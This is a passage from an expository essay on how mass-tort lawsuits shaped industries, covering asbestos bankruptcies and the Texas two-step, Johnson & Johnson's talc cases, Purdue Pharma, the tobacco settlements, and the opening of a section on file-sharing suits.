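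Companies then turned back to bankruptcy, which could still bind future claimants. Stiglitz and colleagues counted only one company that filed because of asbestos between 1994 and 1997, and 35 between 1998 and late 2002. One chief executive told *Fortune* that every asbestos defendant should have filed the day after the courts rejected the *Amchem* settlement. The rulings were probably not the only cause, because claims were also surging. Five major defendants that RAND studied each received 15,000 to 20,000 claims a year in the early 1990s and about 50,000 in 2000.

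### Who bore the cost

White argues that the bankruptcies made the asbestos litigation worse. Bankruptcy can resolve a mass tort with a single defendant, such as the suits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker went through Chapter 11 in the 1980s. But asbestos claimants could sue dozens of companies. When one company filed, it stopped paying, and its trust later paid only a fraction of each claim, so plaintiffs' lawyers looked for solvent companies to sue instead. In states with joint and several liability, the remaining defendants also had to cover the bankrupt company's share.

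Stiglitz and colleagues illustrate the process with two companies that together owe a claimant $500,000. If one files for bankruptcy before paying its $250,000, the other may owe the full amount, which makes its own bankruptcy more likely. They call this a "domino effect" and point out that it gives a company a reason to push its liabilities onto others by filing.

Payments fit this account. Companies outside the traditional asbestos business paid about a quarter of asbestos costs in the early 1980s and about 60% by the late 1990s. But plaintiffs' lawyers had other reasons to sue more companies, since adding another defendant to a suit costs little and may bring another settlement. It is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from bankruptcies. If White is right, Chapter 11 helped produce the poorly targeted litigation that RAND criticised.

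Workers also lost jobs, wages and retirement savings. Stiglitz and colleagues identified 61 companies that had filed for bankruptcy because of asbestos. They found that over roughly the five years before each filing, 31 of these companies together lost about 52,000 more jobs than their industries' trends would predict. They scaled this up to about 60,000 to cover the companies without data. They estimated that each displaced worker would lose $25,000 to $50,000 in wages over a career. Workers with company retirement accounts lost an average of about $8,300, roughly a quarter of the account, because they held their employer's shares.

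The American Insurance Association commissioned the study, and its members had an interest in showing that asbestos claims hurt ordinary workers. The method probably overstates the losses from asbestos because it attributes the whole gap between each company and its industry to asbestos, though some of the companies may have been badly run or losing customers anyway. The pension estimate uses only six companies. The job losses came before the bankruptcy filings, so they reflect asbestos liability more than bankruptcy itself. According to the study itself, total American employment fell by less than these figures suggest, because many workers found other jobs, and some shrinkage of asbestos manufacturers was appropriate.

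Stiglitz and colleagues conclude that making these workers bear the cost does little to encourage safer choices, because most of them had no say in the decision to use asbestos and some had not yet joined the company when it was made. This conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers.

### The Texas two-step

Manville's shareholders gave up most of their company in exchange for protection from lawsuits. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific, a large maker of paper and building products, tried to get the same protection without putting its main business into bankruptcy. According to Bloomberg Law's *'Two-Step' Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026), it was the first company to use the Texas two-step, in which a solvent company moves its liabilities into a subsidiary and puts the subsidiary into Chapter 11 bankruptcy.

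Texas law allows a company to split into two companies and choose which one receives each asset and debt. One, the healthy company, takes the factories, brands and most of the cash. The other takes the injury claims and, usually, a funding agreement in which the healthy company promises to pay the claims up to some limit. The company with the claims then files for bankruptcy and asks the court to freeze lawsuits against the healthy company as well. The healthy company keeps operating without a bankruptcy judge's supervision. If the plan succeeds, a section 524(g) injunction frees both companies from asbestos claims.

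Creditors can ask a court to undo a transfer that strips a company of its assets without giving it fair value in return. The funding agreement helps defend against this challenge because the parent's promise to pay can count as fair value, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*.

Georgia-Pacific's subsidiary, Bestwall, has been in Chapter 11 ever since. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, refused to end the case. The court decided only a question of jurisdiction and declined to judge the two-step itself, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the claimants' appeal on 1 June 2026, according to Mealey's *Supreme Court Declines To Review Georgia-Pacific Spinoff's Bankruptcy Case* (2026). Claimants had also hoped that an independent trustee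 would take over the case and speed up a settlement, but a bankruptcy judge refused to appoint one in August 2026, according to Weston's *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn* (2026).

### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

Johnson & Johnson tried the two-step against tens of thousands of people who blamed its talc products for their cancer. Some of them alleged that the talc contained asbestos, which the company denies. In October 2021 the company moved the claims into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because LTL was not in financial distress. LTL's funding agreement, which was supposed to show that claimants had lost nothing, gave it access to about $60 billion.

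LTL filed for bankruptcy again in April 2023, within hours of the dismissal, with a weaker funding agreement and an offer of $8.9 billion. A judge dismissed that case in July, again for lack of financial distress. In September 2024 another Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in Texas with a plan worth about $9 billion. The judge rejected it in March 2025, citing serious irregularities in the claimants' vote and unlawful releases from liability for companies and people who had not filed for bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson chose not to appeal (ABC News, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*, 2026).

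Johnson & Johnson's bankruptcy attempts had held up the lawsuits for more than three years. In July 2026 the company agreed to pay about $5.5 billion to settle roughly 76,000 ovarian cancer claims, an average of about $72,000 each, provided that at least 95% of the remaining claims took part (Johnson & Johnson, 2026). The company was in a strong position because, five days before the announcement, a federal judge had ordered the plaintiffs to show why their claims should not be dismissed. The judge issued the order because the plaintiffs had withdrawn their experts on what caused each plaintiff's cancer in two test cases.

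Even so, the deal may be better for current claimants than the bankruptcy plan was. It leaves out future claims, so people who fall ill later can still sue. Chris Seeger, a plaintiffs' lawyer who helped negotiate the deal, says in Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026) that this exclusion freed more money for current claimants. He expects the company to pay all claims within 18 months, whereas the bankruptcy plan would have spread payments over more than a decade. Seeger has an interest in praising his own deal, but faster payment would help people with cancer.

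The bankruptcies had little to do with whether the product stayed on the market, because the company had stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States in 2020, before it created LTL.

### Purdue Pharma

Courts had sometimes used Chapter 11 to protect owners as well as companies, including in cases that did not involve asbestos. In the Dalkon Shield case, according to *The Mass Tort Claimants' Bargain*, the plan ended the liability of the Robins family, which had run the company, and gave shareholders about 22% of the proceeds from its sale. These shareholders did far better than Manville's.

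The Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, sought similar protection. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, but the Sacklers did not. They offered up to $6 billion in return for an order barring opioid lawsuits against them, including suits by people who had not agreed to the deal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Bankruptcy Code does not allow this. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that a bankrupt company gets relief from its debts by putting its assets before the court, and that the Sacklers wanted the same relief without putting up theirs. Section 524(g) showed that Congress could authorise such orders, but it had done so only for asbestos.

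Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ruling would hurt opioid victims, who had overwhelmingly voted for the plan and might get much less by suing the Sacklers one at a time. The negotiations that followed instead produced a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025. People who reject the deal can still sue the family. The ruling may have strengthened the claimants' bargaining position by taking away the family's guaranteed protection from lawsuits.

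*Purdue* left section 524(g) intact, so the two-step remains available for asbestos claims, at least in the Fourth Circuit. A company facing other kinds of claims, including an AI developer, can still file for Chapter 11, but it cannot count on a plan that shields its parent or owners from claimants who object. Companies also still use ordinary bankruptcy trusts. In August 2026, Vi-Jon, a maker of bath products, filed for Chapter 11 with a plan to pay talc claims from a trust holding $25 million and some insurance rights, Law360 reported in *Bath Product Maker Vi-Jon Hits Ch. 11 With $25M Talc Deal*.

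### Speed, equal treatment and future victims

Once a trust is running, it can plausibly pay people faster than the courts, as defenders of these devices say, because claimants apply with medical and work records and do not have to prove fault. But getting a trust running can take years, and few people with mesothelioma can wait that long. Manville took six years, and Bestwall has spent about nine without reaching a settlement. *The asbestos Texas two-step* (Weston, 2026) describes tens of thousands of cancer claims frozen in North Carolina.

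The argument that bankruptcy treats claimants equally is stronger. White describes one large asbestos settlement that paid $263,000 to each claimant from Mississippi and $14,000 to each claimant from Pennsylvania and Ohio with the same disease. A trust pays both groups according to one schedule. But equal payments can still be very low, and claimants lose the chance of a jury trial. In a Bloomberg Law article, *Texas Two-Step Spat Revival Deserves Supreme Court's Attention* (2026), lawyers supporting the Bestwall claimants argue that solvent companies are using bankruptcy to avoid the ordinary courts and their procedural protections. Bestwall replies that Congress specifically authorised this treatment of asbestos claims. Congress did authorise the trusts, but it modelled them on a company that had put its whole business into bankruptcy and given most of its shares to the victims.

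The best argument for a trust is that it keeps money for people who are not yet ill. Without one, early claimants might have taken everything Manville had. But that argument applies only if the company is in real danger of running out of money. Someone who develops cancer in 2045 would rather have a share of a trust than a claim against a company that ran out of money in 1990. If the company is likely to be as rich in 2045 as Johnson & Johnson is today, the same person may be better off keeping the right to sue.

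## What did the tobacco lawsuits change, and what did they leave alone?

Unlike many of the leading asbestos manufacturers, the leading cigarette manufacturers never went bankrupt, although smoking has killed far more Americans than asbestos has. In 1998 they settled with the states on terms that let them pass most of the cost on to smokers. Cigarettes became more expensive and people smoked less, but a few large companies kept nearly all of the market.

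### Why smokers lost for forty years

*The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) divides the lawsuits into three waves. From 1954 to 1965, smokers mostly claimed that the companies had broken a warranty or failed to warn them of the danger. By the time the second wave began in 1983, the law had become more favourable to plaintiffs, but every pack had carried a health warning since the mid-1960s, so a company could tell the jury that the smoker had known the risk and accepted it. The asbestos makers could not make this argument about Clarence Borel, who had believed the dust dissolved in his lungs.

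The cigarette companies also refused to settle, and would spend millions of dollars to win each case. Bulow and Klemperer compare this to economic models in which an established firm fights every early challenger, even at a loss, to discourage later ones. Defending a single suit could cost a company more than the claim was worth, but winning it helped discourage suits by tens of millions of other smokers, because lawyers who earned nothing unless they won had little reason to take the next case. According to *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010), the industry had never paid an individual smoker's claim before the 1998 settlement. A Florida jury found for a smoker in 1996, but a higher court overturned the verdict in 1998.

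Cigarette consumption in the United States peaked in 1963 at 4,345 a year per adult, and by 1997 it had fallen by 44%, to 2,423. Damages cannot explain that fall, because the companies were not paying any. The more likely causes are the medical evidence, the warnings on packs, cigarette taxes, and the 1971 ban on television and radio advertising. Any estimate of what the later lawsuits achieved has to account for this earlier decline.

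### Leaked documents and a defector

The third wave of tobacco lawsuits began in 1994. R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest cigarette company, was defending 54 cases at the end of that year and 540 by March 1998.

One reason for the increase was a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had sorted files for a law firm defending the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, stole about 4,000 pages of the company's documents. He gave them to Richard Scruggs, a plaintiffs' lawyer, in return for a job and gifts, including money for a house. Scruggs could not introduce the stolen papers in court, but copies spread, and in July 1995 the University of California professor Stanton Glantz posted them online. The documents indicated that the companies had hidden information about the health effects of smoking.

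This weakened the companies' best defence, which was that warning labels had told smokers about the risk. Even a smoker who has read a label can claim that the manufacturer knew much more and concealed it. Plaintiffs' lawyers also began to argue that the labels had never warned of addiction.

The next break came from Liggett, the smallest of the five main companies, which had less than 2% of the market and was close to bankruptcy. In March 1996 it settled with five states, agreeing to pay each $1 million over ten years plus a share of profits it was not then making. In return for these light terms, it handed over secret industry documents and admitted that smoking was dangerous. Bulow and Klemperer consider this a turning point. A company with little to lose had a strong incentive to betray the others, and the industry's policy of never settling worked only while every company kept to it.

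Discovery then made far more material public. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to let the state put the documents from its case online, where any later plaintiff could use them. This made each new case cheaper to bring and partly undid the companies' old strategy of making lawsuits too expensive.

### Why the states sued for medical costs

Private lawyers first tried to solve the cost problem with a class action, which 65 law firms filed jointly in March 1994 on behalf of addicted smokers across the country. The Fifth Circuit rejected the class as unwieldy in May 1996, and the lawyers turned to class actions in individual states.

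The attorneys general instead sued for what their states had spent on smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Taxpayers had never chosen to smoke, so it was harder for the tobacco companies to argue that the plaintiff had accepted the risk. A state could also use statistics to show how much illness smoking caused, without proving why any particular patient had fallen ill. Private lawyers ran many of these cases for a share of the winnings, so these government suits depended heavily on private money. Lawyers have since tried the same combination of internal documents and state suits against social media and chatbot companies.

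Some states changed the law to help their own lawsuits. A 1994 Florida statute let the state rely on statistical evidence and barred tobacco companies from arguing that smokers had assumed the risk. It also let courts divide damages by market share, regardless of which brands the patients had smoked, and it applied to past conduct. Maryland and Vermont later removed some of the industry's defences too.

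Even so, the states had to show that the companies had done something wrong and that this had cost the states money. Viscusi had estimated that smoking saved governments and insurers money overall, because smokers died earlier. He calculated that each pack sold added 58 cents in medical costs and lost 43 cents in taxes on earnings, but saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing home care. Including some smaller items, the net saving was 32 cents a pack. Mississippi, the first state to sue, attacked this reasoning as "ghoulish" before the companies had raised it, and the states claimed their gross Medicaid costs instead.

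Mississippi had a good reason to object to subtracting the pensions that dead smokers never collected, because a company would then owe less the younger its customers died. But even a complete victory for the states, with no pensions subtracted, would have made the companies pay for only part of the harm they did. Most of the harm of smoking falls on smokers themselves, who lose years of life, and the state suits did not seek damages for that.

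### The national deal of 1997

In June 1997 the four largest companies reached a national agreement with most of the attorneys general and the class action lawyers. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years. Of this, $10 billion would be a lump sum, and the rest would come from a charge on every pack, starting at 35 cents and rising to 62 cents after five years. In return, the agreement would end the state suits and class actions, rule out punitive damages for past conduct, and limit payments on individual claims to $1 billion a year.

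Bulow and Klemperer explain that the companies would accept such a large bill because smokers would pay nearly all of it. Smokers are not very sensitive to price. A common estimate is that a 1% rise in price reduces cigarette sales by 0.4% (an elasticity of demand of −0.4), so a 62-cent rise on a pack costing about $2 would reduce sales by about 12%. If the companies kept the same profit on each pack they still sold, they would lose about $1 billion of their roughly $8 billion in annual profits, while the governments would collect about $13 billion a year.

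Federal Trade Commission staff reached a similar conclusion. They calculated that the companies could buy protection from civil suits for as little as 17% of the present value of their future profits. The deal also included an exemption from antitrust law. The staff estimated that if the companies used it to coordinate prices, they could gain $123 billion in after-tax profits over 25 years. The industry disputed the profit forecasts but did not address the point about coordination.

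Only Congress could limit the right to sue and grant an antitrust exemption, so the deal needed legislation. The negotiators had left out congressional leaders, and most public health groups had refused to take part. One objection was that "there's no negotiating with killers." A Senate committee approved a bill in April 1998, but the health groups lobbied to make it tougher. Later versions raised the charge to $1.10 a pack and removed the legal protections the companies had wanted. The companies withdrew their support and ran television advertisements calling the bill a huge tax increase. On 17 June 1998 the bill's supporters failed to get enough votes to end debate, and it died.

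Five months later, the companies and the attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement, a smaller deal that did not need Congress's approval. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for a total of $36.8 billion.

| | National deal, 1997 | Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $206 billion, to 46 states |
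| Charge per pack | 35 cents, rising to 62 | About 35 cents |
| State suits | Ended | Ended |
| Class actions and punitive damages | Ended for past conduct | Unaffected |
| Individual smokers' suits | Payments capped at $1 billion a year | Unaffected |
| Regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Accepted | Not included |

### Why companies that had not lost still settled

No state had won a verdict when the companies settled, and Viscusi and Hersch see no apparent reason for them to give in. The companies had an almost perfect record in lawsuits brought by individual smokers, and the states would have to prove the same kind of wrongdoing. A court had dismissed Iowa's case. Alabama had refused to sue because its lawyers thought the legal theories were weak. It still received a share of the settlement slightly larger than its share of the medical costs.

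Share prices suggest investors were much more worried. In March 1997 the market valued RJR Nabisco, the parent of R.J. Reynolds, at $15.4 billion including debt. Bulow and Klemperer subtract $8.7 billion for its stake in the food company Nabisco and $5.7 billion for its foreign tobacco business. That leaves about $1 billion for an American cigarette business that made $1.5 billion in operating profit that year. At the multiple of earnings they use for the foreign business, the American business would have been worth nearly $13 billion. Declining sales justify some of the discount, but investors evidently thought lawsuits might take most of the future profits.

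The investors' view is more convincing than the companies' record in court, which the companies had built before the documents came out and under rules that several states were now changing. Mississippi settled just before trial, and Minnesota settled when its trial was nearly over. If one large loss could ruin a company, it had good reason to settle every large case, even if it could win most of them.

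The settlement was also cheap for shareholders. If sales fell by 8% and profit per pack stayed the same, the companies would lose a little over $600 million a year, while the states would receive around $8 billion. Viscusi and Hersch add that news of a possible settlement had raised the companies' share prices. They suggest that executives may have wanted this short-term gain even if they foresaw that the deal would encourage more lawsuits.

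### How the Master Settlement Agreement works

Payments under the Master Settlement Agreement depend mostly on how many cigarettes the companies sell in the future, whereas ordinary damages depend on the harm a defendant has already done. *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (Gruber, Hartman and colleagues, 2002) describes how the payments are calculated. Before adjustments, the main annual payment began at $4.5 billion in 2000 and rose to $9 billion in 2018, where it remains indefinitely. It increases each year with inflation or by 3%, whichever is greater, and falls by 0.98% for every 1% that cigarette sales are below their 1997 level. If sales were 20% below that level, a scheduled payment of $9 billion would fall by 19.6%, to about $7.2 billion before inflation.

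This formula matters because it affects prices. A charge on each pack raises the cost of every sale, whereas a company owes a fixed sum for past wrongs however many packs it sells, so that debt gives it little reason to charge more. Because all the large companies faced the same charge, each could raise its price without losing customers to the others. They raised prices nationally after each of the four separate state settlements, and by another 45 cents a pack right after the Master Settlement Agreement.

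People who smoked after 1998 have therefore paid for most of the settlement, including people who began smoking long after the deception the states sued over. Viscusi and Hersch also note that a company would pay the same charge on a completely safe cigarette as on a dangerous one. Such a charge discourages smoking but gives companies no reason to make a less harmful product.

Companies that had never been defendants could have undercut the large manufacturers by about 40 cents on a product that cost 20 cents to make, so the deal needed terms for them too. A small company that signed could charge the new higher prices and sell up to 125% of its 1997 volume without paying. A company that refused to sign had to put an amount per pack similar to the settlement payment into escrow for 25 years, in case a state later won a judgment against it. Escrow payments were not tax-deductible, so Bulow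 and Klemperer calculate that a non-signer would have to raise its price by about 55 cents to cover a 35-cent payment.

States had to pass the escrow requirement as a law. A state that did not might lose its entire share of the settlement money, and a state whose courts struck the law down could lose up to 65%. This gave state governments a financial reason to protect the large companies from competitors, including some that did not exist when the deception took place.

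### Prices and smoking

The settlement's clearest effect on smoking came through higher prices. Gruber and colleagues calculate that the 45-cent increase raised prices by about 20%. With a price elasticity of −0.4, sales should then fall by about 8% (0.4 × 20%). They fell by about 6.5% in 1999.

Some of that decline would have happened anyway. Total sales had fallen by an average of about 1.8% a year between 1981 and 1997, and more slowly in the last few years of that period. If sales would otherwise have kept falling at that average rate, the price rise accounts for a little under 5 percentage points of the fall in 1999. The Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service likewise concluded in 2003 that higher prices had reduced smoking less than expected, and that the long decline for non-economic reasons had continued.

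A study by Sloan and Trogdon, cited by Viscusi and Hersch, estimated that the whole settlement reduced smoking by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% among older adults. These reductions are close to what we would expect from the price rise alone. The settlement seems to have helped most among people who were just starting to smoke, who are less addicted and often have less money.

For public health, the higher price mattered far more than the money it raised. Gruber and colleagues estimated that Massachusetts would receive about $4 billion in present value by 2025, while the longer lives of people who smoked less would be worth about $65 billion. This comparison omits the pleasure smokers gave up. But even if only a tenth of the health benefit was a true gain, it would exceed the payments, which only moved money from smokers to the state.

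The marketing limits probably reduced smoking much less than higher prices did. The agreement banned billboards, cartoons, branded merchandise and paid placement in films, and closed the industry's two main trade associations. But outdoor and transit advertising had made up only 6.3% of marketing spending in 1996, and Gruber and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a 10% cut in advertising would lower smoking by only 0.6%. They expected more from anti-smoking advertisements, for which the settlement provided $1.45 billion, but attributed about 90% of the total reduction in smoking to price.

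Companies also moved their marketing money from advertising to discounts and promotional payments to shops. Viscusi and Hersch show that, in 2005 dollars, spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to $10 million in 2005, and magazine advertising fell from $337 million to $45 million, while spending on discounts and these payments rose from $3.4 billion to $10.6 billion. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* reports that price promotion made up 93.4% of the total by 2019. The ban changed what people saw in the street, but the discounts offset part of the price rise that was doing the most to reduce smoking.

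### Did the settlement create a cartel?

Bulow and Klemperer called the state settlements collusive. Companies that secretly agreed to add 40 cents to every pack would be breaking antitrust law. The tobacco companies agreed to the increase with the state attorneys general and paid the proceeds to the states, which dropped their lawsuits in exchange.

In a later speech, Bulow, then the new director of the FTC's economics bureau, gave a hypothetical example. Suppose an environmental group sues all the major coal companies over global warming. They settle by agreeing to pay the group $1 for every ton they sell above 80% of their past sales. Selling one more ton now costs each company $1 more, so the price rises by about $1. But the companies pay the charge on less than a fifth of their coal, so they keep most of the extra revenue. The plaintiff and the defendants gain at the customers' expense.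 A similar settlement could make any concentrated industry more profitable.

The treatment of Liggett fits Bulow's warning. Liggett threatened to stay out of the agreement and sell cheap cigarettes, arguing that its earlier settlements exempted it from the escrow payments. Philip Morris, the largest company, then agreed to pay Liggett $300 million for three fading brands that Bulow and Klemperer valued at about $80 million. Liggett signed the agreement, which let it sell up to 400 million packs a year without paying the charge. Small companies had to pay once they grew past a limit, so the large ones risked less by raising prices.

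Cigarette prices rose by more than the settlement required. *Public Policy and Market Competition* (Ciliberto and Kuminoff, 2010) reports that by the end of 2002 the average pack cost over a dollar more than in 1997, not counting increases in state and federal taxes. Settlement payments amounted to only 44 cents of this increase. The paper uses sales of 291 cigarette products at five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, to compare actual prices with the predictions of six models. Three models assumed that companies competed and three that they colluded, with different assumptions about how far ahead the companies planned. The model that best fitted prices after the settlement assumed that companies colluded and planned for the long term.

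This evidence is suggestive, but it depends on a model with strong assumptions, including that companies can foresee future prices perfectly and that each additional pack costs the same to make. The starting point was also unusual, because Philip Morris had begun a price war in April 1993 by cutting the price of Marlboro by 40 cents, and prices were still low in 1997. Some of the later increase may have been a return to normal pricing, which in this industry was not very competitive. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* reviews studies of the period before 2006 and finds that the large companies behaved as if they were coordinating prices, with little evidence of an explicit agreement.

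Viscusi and Hersch found very little change in cigarette companies' market shares. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The cigarette market scored 3,327 in 1998 and 3,336 in 2005, and Philip Morris had 49% of the market in both years. The 2005 score reflects the 2004 merger of R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson. If the two are counted as one company throughout, the index falls from 4,066 in 1997 to 3,336 in 2005.

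These findings are compatible with the warning about collusion, because the index measures how companies divide the market, not what they charge. If companies stop undercutting one another, none takes customers from the others, and market shares stay roughly the same. The settlement most likely weakened price competition while leaving the structure of the industry much as it was.

The advertising limits could also have helped established brands, since a new company needs to make itself known. Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, compared countries that introduced such limits at different times. Comprehensive bans raised market concentration, while limited ones had little or no effect. The American restrictions still allowed companies to advertise in shops and some magazines, so one would expect about the small change that Viscusi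 and Hersch found.

Small companies gained some ground. Five manufacturers sold 99.9% of American cigarettes in 1997. According to *Mapping of US tobacco industry*, the top five had 95% in 2022. Some of the remaining 5% belongs to companies that signed the agreement, which 40 more companies had joined by mid-2003, so non-signers had an even smaller share. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the escrow payments turned the industry into a cartel and blocked new competitors. The figures support a milder version of this claim, that new companies could enter but had taken very little of the market 25 years later.

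The large companies continued to merge. Reynolds bought Lorillard, the third-largest company, in 2015, and British American Tobacco took full control of Reynolds in 2017. Mergers are common in shrinking industries, and these came long after the settlement, so there is little reason to attribute them to the lawsuits.

### The states become dependent on cigarette sales

The attorneys general had said the money would pay for treating smokers and help reduce youth smoking, but the agreement did not require states to spend it on either. From 2000 to 2005 the states allocated $56 billion, including money they had borrowed against future payments. Viscusi and Hersch report that 30% went to health programmes of all kinds, 22.9% to closing budget gaps and 3.5% to tobacco control.

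Tennessee used its whole share of the settlement to balance its budget, and Kentucky assigned half of its share to help tobacco farmers. Few states spent as much on prevention as the federal Centers for Disease Control recommended. The spending categories show that reducing smoking was a low priority, but they don't show exactly what the settlement paid for, because some of the money may have replaced spending that states would have made anyway.

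Many states also wanted their money sooner. By 2005, 15 of them had raised a total of $16 billion by selling bonds that they would repay from future settlement payments. Investors in these bonds would lose money if the cigarette companies could not pay.

In 2003 a private lawsuit put that income at risk. In *Price v. Philip Morris*, a class of Illinois smokers claimed the company had misled them into thinking "light" cigarettes were safer. The court awarded them $10.2 billion, including $3.1 billion in punitive damages. To appeal, Philip Morris had to post a $12 billion bond, which threatened its ability to make its April payment to the states. Tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value. California cancelled a bond sale, and New York completed a $4.2 billion sale only after promising to cover any shortfall from its own revenue.

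The states had sued Philip Morris for deceiving smokers, but when smokers won a large verdict for deception, the states stood to lose money if the company had to pay. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, ruling that federal regulators had allowed the company to use the word "light". There is no sign that the states' finances influenced that decision. But any policy that quickly reduced cigarette sales would create the same conflict, because states would lose income as people quit.

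### The lawsuits that followed

The settlement ended the state suits and left smokers free to sue. Viscusi and Hersch argue that it made their suits more likely to succeed. The state settlements gave plaintiffs' lawyers a public archive of documents and billions of dollars in fees, which they could spend on new cases. Jurors had also heard that the companies had agreed to pay about $250 billion, which may have made them more willing to assume guilt and to think of damages in billions.

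Some of the verdicts were enormous, but appeals courts reduced or overturned the largest ones.

| Case | Year of verdict | Punitive damages awarded | Result by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Engle* (Florida class action) | 2000 | $145 billion | Court broke up the class and cancelled the award |
| *Boeken* (one smoker) | 2001 | $3 billion | Reduced to $50 million |
| *Bullock* (one smoker) | 2002 | $28 billion | New trial awarded $13.8 million |
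| *Schwarz* (one smoker) | 2002 | $150 million | New trial ordered on punitive damages |
| *Price* (Illinois class action) | 2003 | $3.1 billion | Overturned |

The settlement cannot be the only reason for these verdicts. Lawyers filed *Engle* in 1994, four years before the settlement, and the most damaging documents were already public by 1998. Still, it is striking that an industry that had won for so long began to lose regularly just after it paid to end its largest legal threat.

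*Engle* had the most lasting consequences. The Florida Supreme Court decided in 2006 that the smokers' situations differed too much for a single class action. But it let the jury's general findings stand, including that cigarettes are addictive and that the companies had acted wrongfully. Thousands of Florida smokers could then sue separately without proving these points again, though each still had to show that smoking had caused their own illness. This compromise between mass and individual litigation made each case much cheaper for the smoker. It also spread the companies' losses over many years, which made bankruptcy less likely.

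The federal government brought its own suit in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, addiction, and "light" cigarettes. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up their past profits, but she ordered them to stop using terms such as "light" and to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, the first statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

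Kessler's findings also affect how to judge the safety of cigarettes. Many smokers of low-tar brands inhale more deeply or smoke more, so they may get just as much tar. Viscusi and Hersch report that very-low-tar cigarettes fell from 1.6% of the market in 1998 to 0.6% in 2005, after the settlement, but this doesn't necessarily mean that smoking became more harmful. The lawsuits helped expose the false claim that some cigarettes were safer than others, but they did little to improve the safety of the product.

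### Federal regulation

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. The new law banned most flavours but not menthol, required larger warnings, and prohibited words such as "light" and "mild". Companies had to tell the agency what their cigarettes contained. Viscusi and Hersch see the law as the culmination of the effort that began with the state suits, because the 1997 deal had included FDA regulation and many of the same rules.

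The lawsuits probably helped bring about FDA regulation of tobacco, but the idea did not come from them. The FDA had claimed the power to regulate tobacco in 1996, before the national settlement, and lost in a federal appeals court in August 1998. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2000, so only Congress could give the agency the power. The documents from the lawsuits and the 1997 negotiations made regulation easier to support, but it did not become law until 2009. In the meantime, the settlement's limits were the main national restrictions on cigarette marketing.

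Taxes eventually raised prices by more than the settlement did. Between 1998 and 2008, all but five states increased their cigarette taxes, and 20 states added a dollar or more per pack. Congress added another 61.6 cents in 2009. The lawsuits may have contributed a little to these increases. Viscusi and Hersch cite an estimate that state taxes in 2002 were 10 cents higher than they would have been without the settlement. That is a small part of the total increase, so the lawsuits share credit for most of the later decline in smoking with legislatures, indoor smoking bans, and changing attitudes.

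### Smoking and profits today

*U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (Brenan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that 11% of American adults had smoked cigarettes in the past week, matching the lowest figure the polling company Gallup has recorded. The official adult smoking rate also reached a new low in 2025, according to *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (ABC News, 2026).

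Britain reached a similar smoking rate without a settlement like the American one. Its Office for National Statistics put adult smoking at 11.9% in 2023. British smokers tried to sue in the 1990s and failed, but the country had high cigarette taxes, a broad advertising ban and a ban on smoking in enclosed public places. The comparison is rough, since the two countries' surveys use different questions and the American documents influenced opinion in other countries too. It still suggests that the United States could have reached today's smoking rate by other means, though perhaps later.

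The companies have remained very profitable. In 1997 Philip Morris made an operating profit of $4.8 billion in the United States from 235 billion cigarettes, or about 41 cents a pack. In 2024 its parent company, Altria, sold fewer than 70 billion cigarettes and made over $10 billion from cigarettes and cigars after settlement payments, or roughly $3 a pack. Prices about doubled over the period, so after inflation Altria earned at least as much as in 1997 from less than a third as many cigarettes.

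## What did the music industry's suits against file-sharing companies stop?

The music industry's lawsuits closed most of the companies that distributed file-sharing software, whereas the large cigarette makers survived the suits against them. Napster, Grokster and LimeWire all closed after losing in court. The record labels had advantages that smokers and asbestos workers lacked. A judge could order a service to stop immediately, and copyright's statutory damages could exceed a start-up's assets many times over. People went on copying music through systems that were harder to stop with lawsuits.

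### The Betamax rule

In 1976 two film studios sued Sony, seeking to hold it liable for customers who used its Betamax home video recorder to copy films and programmes from television. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four, because the Betamax was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

The law professor Picker explains in *Copyright and Innovation* that under this rule, inventors did not have to design a product to minimise infringement or get a copyright owner's permission to enter the market. The amount of infringement did not matter as long as the product had substantial lawful uses. Picker sees this as a trade-off that sacrifices some enforcement to favour innovation. Congress made a similar trade-off in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects online services from damages if they meet certain conditions,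 such as removing infringing material when a copyright owner complains.

### Napster's index

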